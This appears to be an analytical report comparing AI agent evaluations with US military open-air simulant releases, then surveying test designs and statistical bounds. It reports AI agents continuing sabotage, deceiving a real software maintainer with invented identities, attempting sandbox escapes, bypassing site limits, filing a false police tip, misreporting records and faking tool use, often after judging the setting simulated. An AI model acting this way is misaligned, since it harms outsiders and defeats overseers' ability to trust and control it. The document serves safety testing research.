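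That success may not last. In later sabotage tests, AISI placed models partway through a sabotage attempt to see whether they would continue. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI cautions that models are becoming more aware of evaluations and that its tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. Opus 4.7 may be unwilling to continue sabotage, or it may have recognised that it was being tested more often than the other models did.

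By October 2026, this awareness had led Järviniemi and colleagues to leave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their results for the replayed incident. They ran their experiments on the model, but it recognised the simulation so often that they could not be confident what its behaviour meant.

When a model behaves badly in a test, its developer can argue that it knew nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence anyway. Some models also write that they are in a simulation when they are in real use. Mythos 5 was confident that it was in one while it pressed a real maintainer to accept malicious code. An agent that avoids harm only when it believes the consequences are real will do harm when it mistakes real use for a simulation.

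Connecting a test to the real world is the surest way to make it realistic, but AISI's incident shows that this can put people outside the test at risk. AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its hacking tests. It now requires a justification for any access in each test, and is adding finer controls and live monitoring. These measures protect people outside the test, but they may also make the simulation easier to spot. An agent that can reach only a short list of approved websites has one more clue that it isn't on the open internet.

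## Military open-air releases of simulants

Realistic tests put outsiders at risk long before AI agents existed. After the Second World War, the US military released simulants in place of a biological weapon to learn how the weapon would spread through a city. Simulants are substances or organisms thought harmless. The people who breathed them in had not consented, and hardly any of them knew.

### Why the tests moved into cities

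In October 1948, a committee advising the Defense Department warned that the country was particularly vulnerable to sabotage with germs, according to an internal history that the US Army wrote in 1977 and later released with redactions (US Army, 2009). The committee proposed trials in ventilation systems, subways and water supplies, using "innocuous organisms". It assumed that an organism that seemed harmless in a laboratory would also be harmless to everyone in a subway.

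The military could test real weapons only in remote places, which did not resemble the cities it was interested in. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Toxicologic Assessment of the Army's Zinc Cadmium Sulfide Dispersion Tests* (1997) describes three alternatives. British researchers had used scale models of cities, but nobody had established that a model could reproduce all the conditions that mattered. The Army could have built a mock city, but one large enough to behave like a real city would have cost too much. It decided to use real cities and replace the weapon with a simulant.

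The Army reported in 1977 that it had carried out 239 open-air tests between 1949 and 1969. The National Research Council gives a total of 160 tests at 66 locations in the United States and Canada. It cites another volume of the Army's history for the details and does not explain the difference. The locations included forests, deserts and a military proving ground as well as cities, although some accounts suggest that all of the tests took place over cities.

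The releases of zinc cadmium sulfide, a fluorescent powder, were meant to help plan biological attacks on Soviet cities, according to the National Research Council. The Army's contractors looked for North American cities that resembled Soviet ones, and chose Minneapolis, St. Louis and Winnipeg. Officials later described the programme as purely defensive, which fits the 1948 proposal but not these releases.

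### San Francisco, September 1950

The first test over a large area took place in San Francisco. Over six days in September 1950, a Navy ship off the coast released simulants that included *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that lives in soil and water.

*Serratia* forms bright red colonies, which made it popular for tracing how germs travel. Nai's *A Brief History of the Miracle Bacterium* recounts that hospitals deliberately released it in their own buildings, and laboratory handbooks had students coat their fingers in it and shake hands. The Army's history states that scientific and medical experts considered it totally harmless. But a researcher had killed laboratory animals with massive doses in 1903, and doctors had reported the first human infection in 1913. That patient was a healthy young man who recovered, so the case would not have alarmed anyone thinking of healthy people.

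General Anthony McAuliffe, the Army's Chief Chemical Officer, approved the strain on the recommendation of scientific and medical advisers, after he and another officer had each evaluated its safety.

In *Infection Due to Chromobacteria* (October 1951), Wheat, Zuckerman and Rantz described 11 infections with this kind of bacteria at their hospital within six months. They called such infections relatively rare. One patient died with endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining or valves.

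Later accounts disagree about basic facts. The hospital was Stanford University's, then in San Francisco, but Balcom's *This is (Not) a Test* calls it "Berkeley Hospital". Kreston writes in *Blood & Fog* that all 11 patients arrived a week after the release, but the doctors who treated them reported seeing them over six months. Nai dates the outbreak from September 1950 to February 1951.

The patient who died was Edward Nevin, a 75-year-old retired pipe fitter recovering from prostate surgery. Priceonomics dates the start of the infection to September 29 and its spread to his heart to mid-October. Nevin died some weeks after falling ill. Conadera (1981), in *Biological Weapons and Third World Targets*, attributed the death to pneumonia, but the case report, which is a better source, describes endocarditis.

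### Did the release kill Edward Nevin?

The timing and rarity of the infection are suspicious. According to Microbial Menagerie's *Secret Serratia*, the hospital had never recorded a *Serratia* infection before. The patients' bacteria made red pigment, as *Serratia* chosen for tracing does. They all responded to drugs in the same way, so they probably came from a single source.

But that source could have been inside the hospital. All the patients had weakened immune systems and urinary catheters, according to Microbial Menagerie, and a contaminated instrument or a nurse's hands could have carried the bacteria between them. A release over the whole city should also have reached patients at other hospitals, but none in the region reported such cases. The lack of reports is only moderate evidence against a link, because other hospitals may have missed their cases or never published them.

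The later cases are also hard to attribute directly to a release that lasted six days. But if the release infected one patient, the bacteria could have spread through the hospital to the others over the following months. The length of the outbreak is therefore much weaker evidence against the release having started it than against the release having infected each patient separately.

The best evidence against a link came in August 1977, when the US Centers for Disease Control concluded that the military's strain was not related to any infection in the population. Nai reports this finding and calls it surprising. Nai adds that redder strains of *Serratia* seem less able to cause infections, which may explain why decades of tracing experiments did so little known harm. This doesn't help decide between the two explanations of the Stanford outbreak, because the patients' bacteria were also red.

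The link is unproven, and the 1977 finding makes it less likely. A better answer was probably available in 1950, but the Stanford doctors, who searched hard for the source, didn't know that the Navy had released the same species nearby. In a hearing published as the US Senate's *Biological Testing Involving Human Subjects by the Department of Defense, 1977* (1977), J. Mehsen Joseph, who directed Maryland's public health laboratories, said that better information at the time might have made it possible, though difficult, to identify the source. Senator Richard Schweiker said that identifying it was virtually impossible by 1977.

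The military also did not look for harm. Priceonomics observes that the military's report on San Francisco covered many aspects of each release in detail but not the well-being of the people exposed. Cole writes in *Operation Bacterium* that nobody followed up to find out whether the vulnerability tests had caused health problems. The tests measured where a simulant went, so a test could have looked like a complete success even if the simulant made people ill. Kreston quotes the military's conclusion that *Serratia* caused illness so rarely, and the illness was so trivial, that its use "should be continued, even over populated areas".

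### The problem with a safe simulant

At the 1977 hearing, Senator Schweiker asked four scientists whether a safe biological simulant existed. None of them knew of one. Stephen Weitzman, a microbiologist and physician, said that a large city contains many different kinds of people and that almost any organism might cause disease under the wrong conditions. Joseph pointed to people whose defences were already weak. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson added that people on antibiotics may have lost some of the natural bacteria that keep other microbes out.

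Meselson also questioned the evidence that some organisms were harmless. Much of it came from ordinary contact, and breathing in an organism could be more dangerous. This is an example of distribution shift, since the earlier experience was a poor guide to releases that involved a different kind of exposure and reached people whom that experience had mostly left out.

In an invented example, a simulant organism never harms healthy people but infects one in 500 exposed patients who have urinary catheters. A trial with healthy volunteers would find no infections, even with a million participants. If 2,000 people in a city have catheters and all of them are exposed, about four will become infected. Experts could therefore correctly judge the simulant harmless to nearly everyone but miss the risk to these patients.

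The military replied that the danger of a real attack justified a small risk. But that depends on what the tests achieved, and Meselson called them "idle exercises" and knew of no measure resulting from them that had seriously improved the country's security. Protective equipment such as gas masks could be tested in closed chambers. As an outside scientist, Meselson may not have known about every classified use of the results, but the hearing took place eight years after the programme's last open-air test.

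### The family's suit

Sixty-seven of Nevin's descendants sued the government for $11 million in 1977, according to Balcom. They relied on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows people to sue the United States for negligence. The act makes an exception for "discretionary" decisions, which protects officials who have to make policy choices, even if they abuse that discretion.

Court hearings began in San Francisco in March 1981, and the trial court ruled for the government. On appeal, the family accepted that the choice of San Francisco was a protected policy decision. They argued that the choice of bacterium was separate, and that the court could judge whether the Army had chosen it negligently.

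Judge Choy (1983) rejected this argument for the appeals court in *Mabel Nevin v. United States*. General McAuliffe had the final say on the whole test, including the choice of strain, and had to weigh national security, secrecy, the risks of testing in a city and medical concerns. The court did not consider itself equipped to second-guess that decision. The exception determines whether a court may hear a case at all, so the appeals court set aside the earlier judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the suit for lack of jurisdiction.

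The dismissal therefore did not decide whether the bacteria killed Nevin or whether the Army had been careless. The same exception might have protected the government even if McAuliffe had approved the strain without consulting a doctor.

Choy mentions in the opinion that General McAuliffe had refused to allow a test with the same strain in the New York subway, but only to show that McAuliffe was free to overrule the advisers. Choy gives no reason for the refusal, which has attracted suspicion because it might suggest that the general doubted the strain's safety. The military later released a different bacterium in the New York subway.

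The family said they had sued to learn the truth, not to collect damages, and Balcom credits the suit with making previously classified documents public. According to Cole, only a handful of people had sued over open-air tests by 1985, and none had won.

### What the health reviews concluded

The Army used zinc cadmium sulfide in 34 tests. Its contractors described the powder as inert, but cadmium is a toxic metal, and some residents of the test cities later blamed the releases for illnesses. A committee of the National Research Council assessed the danger at the request of Congress.

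The committee found no evidence that the exposures had been high enough to make people ill. It had few studies of zinc cadmium sulfide itself, so it relied mainly on what was known about other cadmium compounds, which it expected to be more toxic. If anything, this should have led it to overestimate the risk. It still recommended animal studies to check how the compound behaves in the body.

In similar British trials, government scientists released zinc cadmium sulfide over populated areas between 1953 and 1964, and live bacteria off the coast of Dorset in the 1960s and 1970s. The Academy of Medical Sciences reviewed the zinc cadmium sulfide trials and concluded that the cadmium should not have harmed public health. The microbiologist Brian Spratt, who reviewed the Dorset trials in 1999, thought the bacteria had posed no danger to the great majority of people, but he could not rule out infections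 in a small number of vulnerable people, such as those with cystic fibrosis or weakened immune systems.

These reviews are fairly reassuring about the average resident. But the reviewers were working decades after the releases, and they inferred the likely effects from estimates of exposure and general medical knowledge. Nobody had monitored the people who lived under the releases, so the reviewers could not compare their health with that of similar people elsewhere. This matters less for a chemical whose toxicity depends mostly on the dose than for live bacteria, because a few infections among very ill hospital patients could have gone unnoticed.

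### Secrecy

On August 30, 1950, weeks before the San Francisco test, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson ordered that nobody speak publicly about biological warfare. According to the Army's history, even witnesses before Congress were to say they were not authorised to discuss it.

The Army needed help from police departments and local officials in the cities where it held the zinc cadmium sulfide tests, so it falsely told them that the tests were about using smoke to hide cities from aircraft. Balcom adds that the military planted a false story in a Minneapolis newspaper, and that researchers in the New York subway carried letters describing their work as routine industrial or air-quality tests.

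The San Francisco release stayed hidden from the public for a quarter of a century, until *Newsday* revealed it in November 1976. The Senate held hearings in March and May 1977. Senator Schweiker criticised the programme but praised the Army for producing what was probably the most comprehensive report any government had published on such work.

The secrecy was unsafe as well as dishonest. If the Army had told the city's health department about the release, the Stanford doctors might have been able to compare their patients' bacteria with the Army's while the outbreak was still going on. Meselson and Weitzman argued at the hearing that openness would make serious mistakes less likely, because outside scientists could object to a plan before anyone carried it out.

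### Were the people under the releases test subjects?

The Nuremberg Code of 1947, written in response to Nazi medical experiments, requires the voluntary consent of anyone who takes part in an experiment. Kreston considers the San Francisco release one of the largest violations of the code. The military answered that the release was not an experiment on people. Balcom reports that, at the 1977 hearings, it described the residents as "unwitting bystanders, not targets".

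The National Research Act of 1974 required federal agencies to submit each research project on human subjects to a review board, which is supposed to consider informed consent. But in 1985 a Pentagon official told Cole that people exposed in an open-air test would not count as subjects, because the test did not affect an identifiable group. The Pentagon also regarded such a test as comparable to a battlefield exercise or a trial of a new weapon, which it did not consider research on humans. Alexander Capron, a law professor who had headed a White House commission on bioethics, thought it "pretty clear" that the exposed population was the subject of the experiment.

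The military's distinction has some merit, since a researcher who measures pollution in a street is not experimenting on the people who walk down it. But that researcher does not release the pollution, and the people's presence does not affect the result. Weitzman asked why the military could not have used a deserted mine instead of the New York subway. According to Balcom, the military wanted to know how people going about their ordinary business would spread the simulant. If so, the passengers were part of what it was studying. Telling them about the test might also have spoiled it, because some would have avoided the subway.

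Another objection concerns where the tests were held. Balcom writes that the zinc cadmium sulfide tests in St. Louis concentrated on poor districts after residents of Minneapolis had asked awkward questions, on the theory that poor people would ask fewer. St. Louis was already on the list because it resembled Soviet cities, so this explanation applies only to the choice of districts.

In 1951, the Navy exposed workers at a supply base in Norfolk, Virginia, to a fungus. Balcom states that the Navy chose the fungus because it believed Black workers were particularly susceptible to it. In the quoted passage of its report, however, the Navy described Black people as more susceptible to the disease that the fungus simulated, and worried about how their illness would affect naval supplies. Even on that reading, the Navy picked these workers because it thought a real attack would hurt them most,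 and it exposed them to a relative of the real agent without asking them.

The releases were part of a larger pattern. GAO's *Human Experimentation* (1994), a summary of testimony by Congress's audit office, identifies hundreds of military and security experiments on hundreds of thousands of people, though the exact numbers may never be known. Some of the experiments lacked basic safeguards, or had safeguards that nobody followed.

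In 1977, the House considered a proposal to make the military inform local officials before an open-air test in a populated area. Meselson worried that requiring only health officials' approval would make such tests seem acceptable, and preferred requiring informed consent, which would "totally rule out" large ones. Congress required the military to notify officials that year. In 1997, it replaced this requirement with a ban on testing chemical and biological agents on civilians. The law makes exceptions for purposes such as medical research and protection against weapons, but each person tested must give informed consent beforehand.

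The ban covers organisms that can cause death, disease or certain other kinds of damage. Its application to a simulant can therefore depend on whether the simulant is judged harmless, which was in doubt in San Francisco.

### The comparison with AI testing

To make its open-air tests less dangerous, the Army released a simulant in a real city instead of the actual weapon. AI sandboxes reduce the danger by running the real agent in a simulated environment, where there is nobody to hurt. A test with live internet access uses both the real agent and a real environment, so its safety depends on limits to what the agent may do.

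Such limits can fail in the same way as the belief that *Serratia* was harmless. Anthropic's rules for Claude Haiku 4.5 did not forbid submitting forms. Submitting a form is harmless on most websites, but not on the police page where the model left its false tip. The omission was reasonable for typical pages, but because pages were selected at random, the model was likely to reach an exception eventually.

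Consent is difficult for similar reasons. The Philadelphia detectives had not agreed to be tested, and neither had the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive during AISI's exercise. Nobody could have asked them in advance, because the testers did not know whom the agents would approach. Asking would also have changed the result, because a maintainer who knew that a contributor was an AI agent under test would have treated its code with more suspicion.

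A company could argue, as the Pentagon did, that these people were bystanders because the test was measuring the model. Capron's answer would also apply here, at least where a test depends on how real people respond. It applies less well to the AISI case, because AISI wanted its agents to use the internet for tools and had not planned for them to deal with strangers.

The comparison fails on intent. The Army deliberately exposed the residents of San Francisco and hid it from them, whereas Anthropic's agents reached real organisations by accident and the company published the first incidents itself. Anthropic took months to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip, but the Army kept its secret for 26 years.

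AI testers can also find out much more about what happened, because they have transcripts of what their agents did. In San Francisco, the only people looking for the cause of the infections did not know there had been a test. But transcripts help only if someone reads them, and Anthropic missed one of its incidents for months.

The dangers are different. *Serratia* could infect patients but not seek them out, and the uncertainty was about how a known organism would affect different people. An AI agent's harm depends on what it chooses to do, and Mythos 5 invented several identities to put pressure on one particular person. The Army could have used a list of vulnerable people to judge the risk of its test, but AISI could not have learned from such a list that a software maintainer was in danger. However, a tester can shut down an agent partway through a run and sometimes repair the damage,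 while nobody could recover the bacteria once the ship had released them.

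## Tests that add the missing conditions

Testers have tried four ways of adding the missing conditions: recreating a past incident, planting obstacles in an ordinary task, replaying records of real use with a new model, and letting the agent work on live systems. Only tests on live systems put outsiders at risk, but the other three all leave out some real-world conditions.

### Rebuilding known incidents

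After its agents broke into real organisations, Anthropic simulated those incidents and the ones AISI and OpenAI had reported. It used its standard auditing software, in which a language model called the auditor makes up the environment and tries to get the model under test to behave badly.

The main scenario is a capture-the-flag task with a faulty set-up, so the only solution lies outside the limits of the exercise. The agent can reach a realistic but simulated internet. Anthropic ran each model 150 times and counted the runs in which the agent did something severely harmful, which meant faking an identity, planting a malicious program, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. A second scenario uses ordinary programming work that the agent cannot finish without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox.

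| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape during programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst in all the replications, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape but did serious harm in a third of the hacking runs, so a company that had rebuilt only one of the two scenarios could easily have misjudged the model.

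The percentages are hard to interpret, partly because the auditor tries to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Anthropic also doesn't know how often deployed agents face an impossible task with unclear permissions. At a harm rate of 82%, such tasks would add about 8 harmful runs per 100,000 if they came up in one run in 10,000, and 820 if they came up in one run in 100.

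A second problem is that models are right when they call the setting simulated. In every run with severe harm, the model had expressed a belief that at least part of the setting was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

Suppose one model attacks only when it notices an actual flaw in the simulation, such as messages from "people" that read like a language model's writing. Another convinces itself that everything is fake, whatever the evidence. Both might attack in 33% of the simulated runs, so the replication couldn't be used to distinguish them. On the real internet, the first would find no such flaws and leave people alone, while the second would attack as often as before. Mythos 5 has already attacked real systems while calling them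 simulated, so its 82% is fairly easy to believe. For Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the closest evidence is the replays of real transcripts, which gave mixed results.

A third scenario copies parts of the attack on Hugging Face. The agent gets a task it can't complete honestly and a warning that exploiting an unrelated weakness won't count. It can also find a message board with notes from other agents on how to carry out the attack. Anthropic kept the hacking easy so that the result would depend on the model's willingness, not its skill. None of the eight models in the table attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage cheating attacked in 38% of runs. Without this comparison, the zeros could have meant that the scenario would never lead any model to attack.

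But a board with a few notes on it is much milder than the original, where about 1,200 agents recruited and pressured one another. Anthropic is adapting its tests to include several agents at once and runs of thousands of turns.

### Planting obstacles and impossible tasks

Testers can also take an ordinary task and break something in it. Chen and colleagues, for example, modified software-repair tasks to include obstacles that only outside help could remove. The tester knows in advance that the right response is to stop and report the problem, and can give every model the same obstacle.

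Impossible tasks contributed to several of the 2026 incidents, but Anthropic had no test in which a hacking exercise both lacked a permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has now added one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle before they run it, because agents that can't finish a task often look for another way to do it.

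These policies are compatible. Testers can use an impossible task in a sealed simulation to see what an agent does when it is stuck, but if the test has an accidental route to the internet, the same task can lead the agent to get into a stranger's computer. Testers need to know which tasks are impossible, and OpenAI's testers apparently didn't know whether many of the tasks in ExploitGym were possible.

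*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing of scenarios that contain traps. It divided unsafe behaviour into 16 types, such as drifting away from the original goal or trusting misleading information. For each type, people wrote seven complete scenarios, and GPT-5.4 wrote 100 more based on them. Automatic checks reduced the 100 to 60. With the seven written by people, that made 67 scenarios per type and 1,072 in total.

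In one scenario, the agent helps close out building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed all its inspections, but the original records show that it still needs a second fire-safety inspection. GPT-5.4 plays a user with a deadline. In the run the paper prints, the agent looked up the records, which showed the pending inspection, but then wrote that it had found nothing to block the permit. When the user pressed again, the agent finalised the permit.

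Twelve models went through every scenario twice, once with a prompt saying that the agent was trusted to work independently within its normal duties, and once with a prompt warning it about risks and about acting outside those duties. A language model then judged from the record of each run whether the agent had behaved safely. On average, 47.1% of runs were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10%, while Llama-3.3-70B exceeded 80%.

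The agents did worst with misleading information, where 77.9% of runs were unsafe, and better where the limits of their authority were clear. The warning to be careful helped most models, but it didn't identify which record was wrong, and it helped less in the group of scenarios that includes misleading information.

Every scenario contains a trap and a user who pushes the agent towards it, so the average of 47.1% doesn't estimate how often deployed agents misbehave. GPT-5.4 expanded the scenarios, built the tools, played the user and served as the main judge, although three other models that judged the same runs mostly agreed with it.

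The runs were also short. Jia and colleagues report a 71.5% failure rate for "long-horizon instability", but they allowed at most four turns per run. They repeated 180 scenarios with a limit of ten turns, which is still far shorter than a two-day programming job. A run of that length probably wouldn't fill the context window, so it wouldn't reveal the kind of failure that affected Summer Yue's inbox.

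The paper concedes that its simulator can't fully reproduce ambiguous surroundings or unreliable tools, and proposes adding them in stages. Testers would first add controlled uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator. They would then move selected scenarios to sandboxed or staging copies of real applications, with the actual tools and interfaces. Finally, they would run limited, monitored trials in real work, where a person has to approve any action that could have serious consequences.

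This order is sensible, but the safety of the later stages depends on their access controls and supervisors. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment when it found a token that could delete the production database. Human approval also protects little if the person accepts whatever sounds reasonable, as Alexey Grigorev did with the "destroy" command.

### Replaying real use

Testers can only plant traps they have thought of. OpenAI's deployment simulations, described earlier, avoid this limit by having a new model continue recorded conversations. Automatic graders count how often its replies contain misbehavior, and this rate serves as a forecast that the graders check against live conversations after the release. The forecast can therefore be publicly shown to be wrong, which is rare for a safety test.

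OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about its use of tools. Across the GPT-5 models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7.

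Some errors were much larger. In the worst one for GPT-5.4, the fake web searches described earlier, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, were about 21 times as common as forecast.

Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Williams and colleagues' method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of 13, about the same as chance.

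A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation came closer for only 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was more accurate in 8 of 11 comparisons where the rate changed a lot, but a company doesn't know before release which rates those will be. The researchers finalised the forecasts before looking at the live results, but the forecasts included a software change made after GPT-5.4 came out, so they were not strictly pre-release.

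Replaying an agent's work is harder, since a single run may depend on hundreds of tool calls. Testers usually can't reconstruct every file and outside service as it was during the original run. But if they let an unreleased model act on the live systems instead, it could cause the harm the test was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' replies. They used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with coding agents. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only versions of network services. GPT-5.4 then tried to pick the real run from pairs of one real and one simulated run. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected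 from guessing.

The original runs also contain real faults, such as a lost connection or a service that briefly went down. These faults are valuable because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, according to Williams and colleagues. But the record of the original run helps less if the new model takes a different route. For example, if the old agent stopped at a rejected password and the new one looks for another, the simulator has to invent everything the new agent finds.

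Several kinds of failure escape this method:

- Rare failures are unlikely to appear. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages.
- Old conversations can't show how a model will use an ability that its predecessor didn't have.
- The main forecasts cover only the model's next reply, so they can miss trouble that builds up over a long exchange. In preliminary experiments, though, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.
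- Graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, and a future model might leave the important parts out.

The main forecasts also excluded business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and programs that connect to the model directly. That leaves out much of the work in which an agent could delete a company's data.

Outsiders face another obstacle because companies keep their users' conversations private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers also need ways to test models under realistic conditions. In 63.9% of comparisons between two OpenAI models, replaying 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 correctly identified which model would misbehave less. This is better than chance, but the conversations are ordinary chats, so they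 provide little evidence of what an agent would do with tools and credentials.

### Testing on live systems

A test on a live system can include every missing condition, even those nobody has thought of, but it also involves people who never agreed to take part. During AISI's test, internet access let agents work like capable human attackers, but it also let Mythos 5 pressure a real software maintainer.

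At the end of August 2026, Anthropic began running hacking tests without internet access by default. Testers were to check the isolation before each evaluation and also have the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. If a test needed the internet, Anthropic would work out with the tester whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that went outside its limits.

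Under the same rules, testers should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording was false in Anthropic's own incidents and gave the agents a reason to think the internet they had found was fake.

These rules were for hacking tests, but the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from an ordinary web task. Anthropic disclosed it on October 9 together with other cases from its evaluations and internal use. In some of these cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

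Anthropic then made the cut in live web access mentioned earlier, which Southern (2026) also reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it has restored access.

The decision doesn't apply to customers' agents, which can still use live websites. If a future model tends to fill in forms with invented facts, a customer's agent may now be the first to do it on a real page.

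How much Anthropic loses depends on how well it can imitate the web. Testers could now build the imitation police site suggested earlier, but they probably wouldn't have thought of it before the false tip. A random sample of the web contains odd situations that no designer would include.

As a compromise, testers could let agents read live pages but send anything the agents submit to a stand-in. This would have stopped the false tip. It wouldn't have prevented all the harm in the earlier incidents, because Opus 4.7 also downloaded real users' data. An agent might also realize it is in a test if the forms it submits never get a normal reply.

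### Which conditions each approach restores

The approaches restore different parts of deployment:

| Missing condition | Rebuilt incidents | Planted obstacles | Replayed records | Live systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live credentials and irreversible actions | Imitated | Imitated | Imitated, using real records | Real |
| Long runs, large data and faults | Limited so far; longer runs planned | Faults are easy to add, but many runs are short | Real histories and past faults, with a short new part | Real, but testers can't choose when faults occur |
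| Strangers and other agents | Played by a model, or present only as notes | Usually scripted or played by a model | Recorded, so they can't react to the new model | Real |
| Uncertainty about whether anything is real | Partly restored; models often call the setting fake | Seldom restored | Mostly restored | Restored |

Replayed records are the best of the three safer options for judging ordinary behaviour, because they keep the real mix of situations and models rarely recognise them as tests. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Replays reveal little about what an agent would do with a stray administrator's password, because few conversations contain one. A test with a planted obstacle can include that password in every run, but it can't show how often the situation will arise in real use.

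Live tests are less informative about rare dangers than their realism suggests, because most live runs are uneventful. Testers may wait a long time for a fault that they could have planted in a simulation in an afternoon.

### Do testers only add what has already gone wrong?

A critic could object that testers add a condition only after it has hurt someone, and several cases support this. Anthropic built its faulty hacking exercise after its agents had attacked real companies. It admits that its testing "did not anticipate" the incidents and that other gaps probably remain. Railway likewise extended its deletion delay to the API after PocketOS lost its database, and Waymo added its alert after the power cut.

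Tests based on past incidents are still worth having, because similar incidents recur. Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025, and agents deleted two more in February and April 2026. A tendency revealed by an incident can also appear in other kinds of work. Mythos 5 attacked real systems during hacking exercises, but it also tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of the runs on ordinary programming work. Anthropic argues in a set of case studies that concrete examples, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, let testers measure similar failures that would otherwise remain abstract.

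Testers can compare the test environment with the deployment and look for differences before any harm occurs. Mastouri and colleagues did this for restarts and shutdowns. They predicted failures, such as a restart erasing an agent's work, and most of them occurred.

Replaying real use is another way to find failures that nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues report that an automatic search of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. However, this is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search. OpenAI also has models search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of its published rules for model behaviour. This method can reveal unexpected problems,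 but only after users have run into them.

The objection still partly holds when agents create the missing condition themselves. OpenAI planned for each agent to work alone in ExploitGym, so comparing the plan with the test would not have revealed a message board that the agents had not yet set up. The warning came from training, where agents had been leaving notes for one another since May.

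## What a clean test record shows, and what is caught after release

A company can test an agent under every condition its testers thought of and see no failures. It must still decide whether to release the agent, and the clean record rules out fewer possible failures than it seems to.

### Zero failures in n runs

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

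(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.03%. If customers start a million runs a day, an agent at that bound would fail 300 times a day. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 300 failures a day. The company would need three million clean runs to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

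Real tests usually support a weaker bound than this. If the task alone determines whether an agent fails, 100 tasks repeated 100 times each provide only as much evidence as 100 runs, and the bound is 3%. Graders also miss failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that every automated judge it examined either flagged too many correct runs or missed real failures. If a grader catches half of all failures and finds none in 10,000 runs, the bound is 0.06%. Testing several versions of an agent and releasing one that passes also weakens the bound. If five versions each fail in 0.03% of runs, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them completes 10,000 runs without a failure.

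The bound also holds only for the mix of situations in the test. An agent that fails at every credential mismatch could pass 10,000 test runs that contain none, then fail 100,000 times a day in deployment if 10% of its million daily runs involve a mismatch.

### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

Most tests of agents find failures, which the developer can fix. The developer then needs to know how likely the next run is to show a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 10,000 runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 12 in 10,000.

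Developers tend to check results as they go and stop testing when the numbers look good, which can invalidate an ordinary statistical bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bound that stays valid however often developers check.

It works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each run that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. In a simple version, the gambler's money grows by 10% after a run without a new kind of failure and shrinks by 90% after a run with one. If the chance is really 10% or more, the game doesn't favour the gambler, who then has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20. A developer can therefore stop testing once the money reaches $20. With no failures, this takes 32 runs, close to the 30 that the rule of three requires. The full method averages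 over many sizes of bet and many starting points, because otherwise a few new kinds of failure early on would leave the gambler with almost nothing.

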